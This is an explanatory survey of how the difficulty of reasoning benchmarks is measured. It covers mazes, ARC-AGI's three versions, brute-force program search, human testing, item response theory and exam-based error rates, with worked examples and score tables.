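Shojaee and colleagues agree that one can't compare different puzzles by their number of moves, and say they use it mainly to track a model's performance within one puzzle. But they doubt that search explains the contrast. They argue that River Crossing with three pairs has a far smaller search space than Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, so the explanation is probably that the training data contained fewer River Crossing solutions.

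However, the size of the search space matters only to a solver that searches. A model that knows the rule for Tower of Hanoi can ignore nearly all of its 6,561 positions, whereas River Crossing has no equally simple rule, so the model has to explore some of its 44 positions. Familiarity may still be part of the explanation, since a model can only use a rule it has learned or worked out. Shojaee and colleagues did not measure how often either puzzle occurs in the training data. One could test their explanation by changing the rules of Tower of Hanoi so that published solutions no longer apply but a simple rule still gives every move.

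### Mazes with long paths

Wang and colleagues also used solution length to choose the mazes for Maze-Hard, the second puzzle benchmark on which they tested HRM. The solver must mark the shortest path from start to goal on a 30×30 grid. They generated mazes with an existing program and kept only those whose shortest path was longer than 110 steps. Maze-Hard has 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing.

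They chose path length as the measure of difficulty because it determines how long a parallel breadth-first search takes. The search labels the start 0, its open neighbours 1, their unlabelled neighbours 2, and so on until it reaches the goal, then follows the labels back down to the start. A graphics processor can label all the cells at the same distance at once, so the number of rounds equals the length of the path.

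An ordinary processor labels the cells one at a time and has at most 900 to label, however long the path is. A maze with a short path and many side passages can therefore take as much work as one with a long path. Neither version of the search guesses or backtracks, so every maze in Maze-Hard would score zero on the measure that Wang and colleagues used for Sudoku.

If a maze has no loops, a solver can find the path by filling in dead ends. In each round, it blocks every open cell that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, and it repeats this until only the path remains. The number of rounds depends on the longest dead end rather than the path, so it may not grow with path length.

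Drozdova, Sirbu and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning*, trained a network on mazes of this kind. The network passes information between neighbouring cells eight times per step, so it can carry information across 40 cells in five steps. The paths average about 120 cells, which is too long to trace in five steps even from both ends at once, yet the network solved 41% of the mazes within five steps. It solved 98% within 50. Filling in dead ends is one possible explanation for the early successes.

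### Mazes with several shortest paths

Maze-Hard also has a flaw in its answer key. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, point out that most of the mazes have several shortest paths, but the dataset marks only one as correct. Even a small open area can cause this. An empty 3×3 room has six shortest paths between opposite corners, because a solver can make the two moves right and two moves down in any order. A solver that chose among these paths at random would match the answer key one time in six.

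Wang and colleagues define a correct answer as any valid shortest path, but Park and Rusch list the published scores on Maze-Hard as exact matches with the marked path. Drozdova and colleagues found that their own network scored 77.9% when only the marked path counted and 86.4% when any shortest path did.

About 90% of the network's shortest paths were therefore the marked ones. This share would probably be lower if the network chose among shortest paths at random, since most mazes have at least two. The network may have learned which path the generator tends to mark, or it may have done best on mazes with only one shortest path. If it learned what the generator tends to mark, part of its score on Maze-Hard doesn't measure its ability to find paths.

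The flaw affects training as well as grading. A network trained on Maze-Hard is penalised for producing any shortest path other than the marked one. Huang and colleagues found that training on these mazes was unstable and that running their networks for more steps did not reliably help.

They therefore built Maze-Unique, in which every maze is a branching tree of corridors with exactly one route between any two cells. They drew pairs of start and goal cells at random and kept those with path lengths in a chosen range. The paths average 119.75 steps, compared with 113.79 in Maze-Hard.

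If path length determined difficulty, a network would score about the same on the two sets, apart from the effect of the answer key. Park and Rusch's results are quite different:

| Network | Maze-Hard | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 74.5% | 51.9% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 85.3% | 58.0% |
| Fixed-Point Reasoning Model, retrained | 85.3% | 94.7% |
| QRR | 85.8% | 97.0% |

The newer networks do better on Maze-Unique than on Maze-Hard, as one would expect if the flawed answer key had lowered their Maze-Hard scores. HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model do much worse, which neither the answer key nor the six-step difference in average path length can explain. Maze-Hard also has loops, while Maze-Unique has only corridors and dead ends, and this difference may affect some networks more than others.

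Differences in training may also be a reason. Park and Rusch trained HRM on Maze-Unique and got 51.9%, while Huang and colleagues report 0.3% for the same design. Scores that researchers get for other people's networks are therefore weak evidence of how hard the mazes are. But *Flow Reasoning Models* lists three networks that solve between 99.9% and 100% of Maze-Unique, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the leading designs.

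### When solution length is a useful measure

Solution length is a good measure of how long a solver can keep applying a rule without a mistake. Tower of Hanoi suits this purpose because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves without making any single move harder to choose. Accuracy per move and where the first error occurs are more informative than the share of perfect solutions, which falls steeply as puzzles get longer even if accuracy per move stays the same. Researchers could also show a model a position from the middle of a long solution and ask only for the next move. A model that answers correctly but fails on the full puzzle can apply the rule but loses track of the position.

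Solution length can also rank instances of the same puzzle, as long as nothing else changes. In Shojaee and colleagues' River Crossing test, the boat's capacity rises from two to three when the fourth pair is added. Three pairs with the smaller boat need 11 crossings, four pairs with the larger boat need only 9, and five pairs with the same boat need 11. A graph of accuracy against the number of pairs therefore mixes the effects of adding pairs and enlarging the boat. Comparing mazes by path length likewise requires keeping the number of loops and the length of the dead ends similar.

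## ARC tasks with only a few examples

In ARC-AGI, the solver has to work out the rule from examples, whereas in all the puzzles so far the solver already knows the rules. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. Grids have at most 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours, and the rules involve only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

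ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, now runs the benchmark and an annual competition. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) gives the median number of example pairs as three. The solver has two attempts at each new grid.

### A small task

The following task is simpler than a real one. R is a red square, B is a blue one, and dots are empty.

| Grid | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
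|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, input | R · · | · · · | · · · |
| First pair, output | · · B | · · · | · · · |
| Second pair, input | · · · | R · · | · · · |
| Second pair, output | · B · | · · · | · · · |
| New input | · R R | · · · | · · · |

In the first pair, a red square at the top left becomes a blue square at the top right. At least two rules would do this. One mirrors the grid from left to right, the other rotates it a quarter turn clockwise, and both paint the square blue. In the second pair, a mirror would put the square at the middle right, but it is at the top, so the rule must be the quarter turn. The top row of the new grid therefore becomes the right-hand column, with blue squares in the middle and at the bottom.

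A program can find the same rule by brute force. Suppose it has a library of six operations: a quarter turn in either direction, a half turn, two mirrors, and painting red squares blue. It first tries each operation alone, and none reproduces the examples. It then tries all 36 sequences of two operations. Four reproduce the first pair, and two reproduce both pairs. These two differ only in whether the turn or the painting comes first, so they give the same answer. The program has tried at most 42 candidates.

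### Why few examples need not mean a hard task

Two or three examples seem far too few because most machine-learning systems need thousands. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the number small by design. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), this prevents systems from solving tasks by statistical pattern-matching. Early results fitted this expectation. In the first public competition, in 2020, no system based on deep learning scored above 1%, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored 0% on the public tasks.

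But a single pair of grids can rule out many rules. A candidate must get every cell of the output right, and a 10×10 grid with ten colours can be filled in 10^100 ways. Wrong rules rarely pass this test unless they closely resemble the right one, as the mirror resembles the quarter turn in the first pair. More examples help to separate these similar rules, but they hardly shorten the search, because the right program stays at the same place in the list.

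The effort depends mainly on how many candidates the program must try before it finds one that fits. That number grows with the size of the library and very quickly with the length of the rule. A library of 100 operations allows 10,000 two-step candidates, a million three-step candidates and 100 million four-step candidates. A task with two examples and a one-step rule is therefore much easier for the program than a task with five examples and a four-step rule.

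### Brute force on ARC-AGI-1

The 2020 ARC competition ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, and drew 913 teams. The winner, who used the name icecuber, wrote a program that solved 20% of the 100 hidden tasks by brute-force search alone.

Chollet and colleagues later reviewed all the 2020 entries and found that 49% of the hidden tasks had each been solved by at least one team. They report that these teams all used some form of brute-force program search. They conclude that a large part of ARC-AGI-1 is too open to brute force to be much use for measuring progress towards general intelligence.

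They also write that combining all the entries would have given a score of 49%. That is probably too high, because a combined system would have received conflicting answers to the same task and had to choose which to submit. Still, a single brute-force entry by Agnis Liukis later reached 40%, so 49% is not far from what one program can do.

One reason is that the rules are short. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, notes that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two reasoning steps. People also found many of them easy, but hardly anyone inferred that a crude search could solve them. ARC-AGI-1 had a reputation as a test that AI could not pass, and top scores rose only from 20% to 33% in the four years after the first competition.

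### Grading tasks by search effort

Researchers could grade ARC tasks the way t-dillon grades Sudokus. They would fix a library of operations and a search order, then count the programs tried before one reproduces all the examples. They should also check that this program solves the new grid, since a wrong rule can fit the examples by accident.

The number of attempts would depend heavily on the library of operations. If "turn clockwise and paint blue" were a single operation, the small task above would take at most seven attempts. Adding this operation would not change which rules the program can express, much as the extra rule about places made 17-clue Sudokus easier without changing their solutions. Between 2020 and 2024, much of the progress on ARC-AGI-1 came from better libraries, including one by Michael Hodel.

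A language model can also generate the programs to try. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per task, ran them on the examples and kept the best. This method scored 42% on the public evaluation tasks in 2024. Chollet and colleagues estimate that a similar method could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of several million dollars for 100 tasks.

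If that estimate is right, doubling the score would take at least 10,000 times as many programs. A minority of tasks would then account for nearly all the search effort on ARC-AGI-1, so the average would be a poor guide to the effort a typical task needs. A search-based system can always score higher by trying more programs, so Chollet and colleagues argue that a score is meaningful only together with the computing power used to get it.

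### How ARC-AGI-2 responded

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It keeps the format and small number of examples of the original benchmark, but its designers tried to make the rules harder to find by brute force. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes larger grids, more objects and rules that combine several ideas. In one task, the solver must cut out a framed area, resize the coloured shapes outside it and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. In another, the colour of a shape's outline determines the side on which to stack it. Such rules take longer programs to express, and each additional step multiplies the number of candidate programs.

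Icecuber's program scored 17.0% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. This drop doesn't show that the new tasks are especially resistant to brute force, because every kind of system did much worse on them:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Icecuber (brute-force search) | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| ARChitects (neural network, 2024 competition) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |

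Icecuber kept a larger share of its score than the other two. But the set has 120 tasks, so 1.6% is about two tasks and 3.0% is between three and four. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise.

Better program search can solve some ARC-AGI-2 tasks. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a system with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks. It used 30 seconds of processor time per task, which cost $0.000035. Hand-written pattern detectors guide which programs it tries. Some of the tasks that icecuber's program failed to solve may therefore have been hard only for a program with that library and search order.

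### Testing ARC-AGI-2 on people

The designers of ARC-AGI-2 graded its tasks by how well people did on them. They paid 407 members of the public, from a wide range of occupations, $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved. The participants made 13,405 attempts at the new grids in candidate tasks and solved 62% of them. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes, and the median successful attempt took 2.2 minutes.

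A candidate ARC-AGI-2 task advanced only if at least two people had each solved one or more of its grids within two attempts. On average, participants completed 75% of the final tasks they tried. Chollet and colleagues report an average completion time of 2.7 minutes per task, whereas *ARC-AGI-3* reports about 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2 and about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The two ARC-AGI-2 figures are hard to reconcile, but by either one, people took several times as long as on ARC-AGI-1.

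ARC Prize often uses the phrase "100% solvable by humans", which describes the panel as a whole. The designers kept a task in the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it. A typical participant failed about a quarter of the tasks that remained.

The designers also used the human results to match the difficulty of ARC-AGI-2's three evaluation sets: a public set, a semi-private set for testing commercial models and a private set for the competition. They distributed the tasks so that people's average accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between the sets. They did not match the public training set, which is easier.

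ARC-AGI-1's public and semi-private tasks were not matched for difficulty, which makes some of its scores hard to interpret. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* reports that HRM scored about 41% on the public evaluation tasks. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% when ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private tasks. The semi-private tasks may have been harder, or HRM's developers may have unintentionally tuned it to the public ones. ARC Prize thinks a nine-point drop is on the high side of normal variation, and expects that a seriously overfitted model would have fallen to 10% or less.

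### ARC-AGI-3 and the random player

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, gives no examples. It consists of 135 small games on a 64×64 grid, and the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. Each game has several levels, and the first serves as a tutorial.

The designers used both a machine test and a human test. In the machine test, programs played the games at random, and the designers accepted a level only if random play would solve it at most once in 10,000 attempts. They were more lenient with tutorials. In one game, random play beats the first level once in 355 attempts.

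For the human test, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it.

Under this rule too, "100% solvable" is a weaker claim than it sounds. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which are meant to be easier than the hidden ones. These results add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game all ten players finished, and in another only two of 14 did.

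Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend on efficiency. For each level, the scoring formula divides the median number of actions taken by people who completed it by the number the AI system took, then squares the result. A system that takes 100 actions where people take 10 scores 1% for that level. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, but this figure doesn't measure the share of levels it completed.

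momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a forum post, calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measures to get the result they wanted. That goes too far, because ARC Prize published the rules and the data that allow anyone to calculate the 42%. But the two numbers do measure different things. The 100% counts games that at least two people completed, while the AI score rates one system's efficiency on every level. An ordinary person who sat down to play all 135 games would score well below 100%.

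### Current scores and costs

AI systems have reached 88% or more on all three versions of ARC-AGI. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $20,000 per task, and 76% with a budget of $200 per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private part of ARC-AGI-2 in the competition results of 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen had the highest score, 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

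| Benchmark | System | Date | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview | Late 2024 | 88% | About $20,000 per task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Yi-Chia Chen | December 2026 | 91.25% | Competition limit of about $0.42 per task |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | September 2026 | 62.7% | About $475 per game |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's setup | September 2026 | 99.9% | About $342 per game |

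ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists the competition limit as a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks. The costs per game are the totals in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* divided by the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

The last two rows show how much scores depend on the test setup. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The provider's setup also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On one public game, no leading model had completed any level beyond the first in the standard setup. With the two settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. The low scores on that game had measured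 the model's memory between turns more than its ability to discover rules.

GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider's setup, according to Faisal. The best entry in the separate offline competition scored 72.56%.

### A training set of 1,000 examples

"Few examples" can also mean a small training set. Wang and colleagues stress that HRM, the network they also trained on Sudoku, learned from only about 1,000 examples. Without training on any of the text used to train language models, it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, above o3-mini-high's 34.5%.

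ARC Prize counts 960 tasks in HRM's ARC training data. Of these, 400 came from the ARC-AGI-1 training set and 160 from a related benchmark, ConceptARC. The remaining 400 were the evaluation tasks themselves. This was not cheating, because HRM was trained on their example pairs but not on the answers to their test grids.

Wang and colleagues then expanded the data by shifting, rotating and mirroring the grids and swapping their colours, which produced up to 1,000 versions of each task, or nearly a million in all. At test time, HRM answered 1,000 versions of each new grid, reversed the transformations and submitted the two most common answers.

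The transformed copies contain few new ideas, but the network can learn from them that colours are interchangeable and that a rule can work sideways as well as upright. A person already assumes this, but a network with random initial settings has to learn it. The figure of 1,000 examples leaves out this extra information, while a count of a million would overstate the variety.

ARC Prize changed one part of HRM's training or design at a time to see what its score depended on:

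| Change | Result on the public evaluation tasks |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size replaces the two-level design | About 5 points lower |
| HRM refines its answer once instead of not at all | 13 points higher |
| HRM trains with up to eight rounds instead of one | Score doubles |
| HRM trains only on the 400 evaluation tasks | 31% instead of 41% |
| 300 transformed copies per task instead of 1,000 | Almost the same |
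| 30 transformed copies per task | Within 4% of the best result |

HRM therefore kept about three quarters of its score without the other 560 tasks. Most of that score came from the examples of the tasks on which it was tested. This fits HRM's input, which is one grid and a code that identifies the task and the transformation, without the task's other examples. HRM has to learn during training which rule belongs to which code, so it can't attempt a new task without more training.

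HRM mostly learned several hundred separate rules, each from about three input-output pairs and their transformed copies, so it is misleading to say that it learned a general skill from 1,000 examples and applied it to new problems. ARC Prize compares HRM's training to program search, with training adjusting the network until it encodes a rule that fits.

Other systems do the same with even less data. CompressARC, which won third place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, trains on a single puzzle at a time and scores about 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the training and evaluation tasks and slightly exceeded HRM's score on the public set. This cost far less than the $148.50 ARC Prize paid to train and run HRM on 100 tasks.

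By contrast, ARC Prize suspects that the leading large models have trained on huge numbers of ARC-like tasks, whether by design or by accident. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC, yet the model correctly translated them into the colours that ARC uses. A model with that training may use the three examples mainly to identify which of many familiar rules applies.

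### Short rules and extra computation

Running HRM for more rounds at test time helped on Sudoku but hardly at all on ARC. Wang and colleagues explain that ARC solutions "generally require only a few transformations". This agrees with the survey's estimate of one or two steps, and with the success of brute force on the same tasks.

A short rule can still be hard to find. With 1,000 possible operations, there are a million two-step programs, but the right one takes only two steps to apply. HRM does most of its searching during training, when it fits a rule to each task's examples, so it only has to apply that rule to the new grid. Its lack of improvement with extra rounds is therefore evidence that ARC-AGI-1 rules are quick to apply, but it is little evidence of how hard they are to find.

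ARC Prize's experiments support this reading. Training HRM with up to 16 rounds of refinement raised its accuracy by more than 15 points even when it had only one round at test time. Additional rounds at test time had a much smaller effect.

### People or programs as the standard

Human solve rates and search effort measure different things. Two people attempted the hidden tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and solved 97% and 98% of them. The 2020 search programs solved about half of the same tasks. Human accuracy was close to perfect both on the tasks the programs solved and on those they didn't, so it could not have been used to predict which tasks brute-force search would solve.

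This weakens one of the claims for ARC-AGI-2. Its public and hidden sets are equally hard for people, with human accuracy matched to within one point, but one set could still contain more tasks with short rules and be easier for a search program. ARC Prize could easily check this by running icecuber's program, or a better one such as Case and Danger's, on every set and publishing the share of tasks it solves in each.

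Chollet and colleagues still have good reasons to rely on people. They want tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", because the benchmark is meant to measure what people can do and machines can't. Search effort alone cannot identify such tasks, because a grid scrambled by a secret code would take a program a very long time to solve, but people would fail on it too. Human testing also exposes ambiguous tasks, and its results don't depend on anyone's choice of operations for the search.

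They also argue that tasks solvable by brute force reward computing power rather than efficient reasoning. A designer who wants to exclude these tasks has to identify them, which is a reason to measure search effort as well. Human results are also imprecise for single tasks. If five of ten people solve a task, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Averages over 120 tasks are far more reliable, so human testing, like guess counts in Sudoku, is better for comparing collections than individual instances.

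ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to combining the two approaches, although a random player is a very weak solver. A slightly smarter search can solve levels that random play cannot. StochasticGoose, which won a preview competition in 2025, learned to predict which actions would change the picture and otherwise explored mostly at random. It scored 12.58% when leading language models were still far from solving the games.

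Counting actions helps distinguish such exploration from understanding. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on games the systems could complete. It reports that this is still true of brute-force systems but no longer of the best models. With the provider's setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

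## Question benchmarks graded by how often models and people fail

Most benchmarks consist of questions, such as chemistry problems, that have an answer key but no exact solver, so no program can count the guesses each one takes. Researchers instead judge a question's difficulty by which models and people get it wrong. They usually turn the record of right and wrong answers into difficulty estimates with item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams.

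### Ability and difficulty on one scale

In the simplest version of IRT, each model has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty b. The chance that the model solves the item is the logistic function of the difference:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of answers. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the chances unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty.

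The raw failure rate is simpler, but it depends on which models made the attempts. Suppose researchers test two weak models, with abilities −1 and 0, on an item of difficulty 0, and two strong models, with abilities 1 and 2, on an item of difficulty 2. In each pair, the models' chances of answering correctly are 27% and 50%, so both items have an expected failure rate of about 62%, although the second is two units harder. IRT can detect the difference if some models attempt both items.

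Failure rates also compress differences in difficulty near 0% and 100%. For a model with ability 0, items of difficulty 0, 1, 2 and 3 have failure rates of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Going from difficulty 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 2 to 3 adds only 7.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, applied this method to 25 benchmarks. They argue that difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are, not only on how many fail. The one-parameter model doesn't quite achieve this. If every model attempts every item equally often, the estimated difficulty depends only on the total number of correct answers. An item that only the strongest model solves then gets the same difficulty as one that only the weakest solves. The items end up in the same order as their failure rates, but with different spacing. (The version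 for multiple-choice questions, which allows for lucky guesses, is an exception.)

### When the mix of items decides which model wins

A benchmark score is an average over its items, so the mix of easy and hard items can decide which model ranks first. If model A solves 95% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, while model B solves 93% and 50%, A scores higher only when more than about 91% of the items are easy.

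| Share of easy items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91.75% | 90.85% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 71.5% |

Model A leads only if more than about 91% of the items are easy. Both rankings are correct, but B is the better choice for hard problems, even if A leads on a mostly easy benchmark.

The one-parameter model can't represent such a reversal, because it gives the AI system with the higher ability a better chance on every item. Sun and colleagues use it only to place items on a scale, and they leave open how each AI system's success rate varies along it. They also tried more flexible versions of IRT, but the one-parameter model did better than the two-parameter one on a standard statistical criterion for 21 of the 25 benchmarks. The two-parameter fits for the other four were unreliable.

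### Two measures of a benchmark's difficulty distribution

For 21 of the benchmarks, Sun and colleagues ran 12 models, from SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters to a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion. They chose the models to cover the whole range of a public leaderboard and ran each one on every item 4 to 32 times. For the other four benchmarks, which test agents on longer tasks, they used published results from 15 to 66 proprietary models. The choice of the 12 models seems to matter little, since leaving out any one of them gave difficulties that correlated at 0.91 or higher with the originals.

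They then rescaled the difficulties in each benchmark so that the easiest item is at 0 and the hardest at 1. Their first measure, which they call difficulty distribution mismatch, is the average distance one would have to move the items to match a target distribution. The target can be any mix that suits the purpose of the test. Without such information, Sun and colleagues use an even spread. A benchmark with four items shows how this works:

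| Item | Difficulty | Position in an even spread | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.275 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.425 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The mismatch is the average of the last column, about 0.24. The second measure is the largest gap between neighbouring items, here 0.8.

Sun and colleagues prove three theorems about these measures. The first bounds how much a mismatch can distort a comparison between two models. Suppose one model's lead over another changes at a rate of at most 20 percentage points over the full difficulty scale. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, has a mismatch of 0.164, so it can misstate the lead by at most 0.164 × 20, or about 3.3 points. If the lead on items spread evenly across the scale is larger than that, the same model will also lead on MATH-500.

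The second theorem justifies the even spread. If nobody knows at which difficulties two models differ, any other target might give little weight to those difficulties.

The third theorem concerns whether a benchmark can detect progress during training. If a model improves only on a range of difficulties no wider than the largest gap, the benchmark may contain no item in that range, in which case no number of repetitions will reveal the improvement. Enough repetitions will reveal improvement over any wider range. This is a worst case, since the improvement would have to stop short of the items on either side. Real progress probably extends to neighbouring items, so a gap is more likely to make an improvement look small than to hide it completely.

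### Results for the 25 benchmarks

Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10.

| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch | Largest gap | Five largest gaps combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
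| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.492 |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.127 |

AIME is an American mathematics competition that researchers often use to track a model's progress during training. In both years, five gaps make up about half of the difficulty scale. ZebraLogic, a collection of zebra puzzles, has the smallest gaps of all 25 benchmarks.

AIME's gaps come mostly from its small size. If 30 items had random difficulties between 0 and 1, the largest gap would average about 0.14, close to the values for AIME. HumanEval is more unusual, because chance would give its 164 items a largest gap of only about 0.035. Sun and colleagues reply that a gap limits what a benchmark can detect whatever its cause, which is true for anyone who relies on 30 problems to monitor training.

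They also tried to fill the gaps by having a language model rewrite existing questions until their estimated difficulty was close to the middle of a gap. Human experts checked the new questions before they were added. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

Because Sun and colleagues rescaled each benchmark separately, their difficulty values can't be compared between benchmarks. A value of 0.5 means halfway between the easiest and hardest items in that benchmark, so the table doesn't show whether the average AIME problem is harder than the average MATH-500 problem.

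The rescaling also makes both measures sensitive to the most extreme items, so a single one can change the assessment of a small benchmark. Removing the hardest item from the four-item example moves the other three to 0, 0.5 and 1. The mismatch then falls from 0.24 to 0.11 and the largest gap from 0.8 to 0.5.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put whole benchmarks on a common scale. They use nearly the same formula as IRT, but apply it to average scores instead of single items:

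score = logistic function of α × (C − D)

C is the model's capability. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability a model needs to score 50%. The slope α is how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is low if a benchmark mixes very easy and very hard items.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, but the overlaps make them comparable. If a model scores 73% on one benchmark and 27% on another, and both have a slope of 1, the second is two units harder. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a 2019 common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

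On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts that GPT-4 would score 83% on WinoGrande and GPT-5 would score 93%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65, GPT-5 would score 50%. GPT-4 would score 26% if the slope were 1, but only 4% if it were 3.

WinoGrande is so easy that Ho and colleagues expect both o1 and o3 to score near the top, which makes it useless for comparing them. FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, is so hard that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0%. Its hardest tier, Tier 4, is far harder than the Visual Physics Comprehension Test. In late 2025, the best models' capability was rising by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, models would take a little under two years to do as well on a benchmark one unit harder, if both benchmarks had the same slope.

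The estimates are least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. If every model scores close to zero, the scores hardly show whether a benchmark is slightly too hard for them or far too hard. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

A single difficulty value also hides differences between model families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, and several Claude models did worse. Guessing can make multiple-choice benchmarks look easier than they are, because the formula allows scores down to zero but a model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25%.

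Sun and colleagues ran 12 models on 21 benchmarks. Their results would allow a similar comparison of single items, but this would require estimating all the difficulties together instead of one benchmark at a time.

### Error rates from a national exam

All these difficulty ratings come from AI models' answers. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) instead uses the error rates of people who took South Korea's national college entrance exam. About half a million people take it each year, and they have far more at stake than the players who solved Sudokus online or the paid participants who tried ARC tasks.

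The dataset contains 664 mathematics problems from 2014 to 2025, of which 339 have human error rates. These rates come from EBSi, the public broadcaster's education platform, which collects answers from a large share of examinees after each exam. The exam authority does not release error rates. EBSi publishes them only for questions worth three or four points, so rates for the easiest questions are missing.

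Human error rates predict the models' failures only moderately well, but better than the examiners' judgement does. The human error rate explains 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy when they answer immediately, and 18% when they reason first. The points that the examiners assigned to each question explain 15% and 5%, respectively.

Human error rates predict the length of the models' answers better than whether those answers are right. With reasoning switched on, answers grew by about 102 tokens for each additional percentage point of human error (correlation 0.59).

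The comparison is not exact because many questions were multiple-choice in the exam, and Park and colleagues removed the options for the models. They still found the same general pattern in the 136 questions that never had options.

Human error rates also share a weakness with models' raw failure rates, because students could choose between versions of the exam. A 60% error rate among strong students indicates a harder question than the same rate among weaker students. IRT could correct for this, but it requires each student's answers, and only totals are available. Time pressure may matter too. The exam lasts 100 minutes, and some students may never have reached questions 29 and 30 out of 30, the hardest that Park and colleagues discuss.

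### Do models fail where people fail?

Park and colleagues also introduce a measure called Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain (DRG). They call a question hard if at least 76% of people got it wrong, and easy if at most 50% did. For each group, they calculate the share of questions on which the model's error rate is higher than people's. DRG is how much reasoning reduces this share on hard questions, minus the reduction on easy ones.

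Models with similar accuracy can have very different DRGs. GPT-5.1 has a DRG of +18.0 and GPT-5 has −4.0, although both score between 86% and 99% with the most reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 has −4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has +24.3. Across 22 model families, the correlation between accuracy and DRG is only 0.34.

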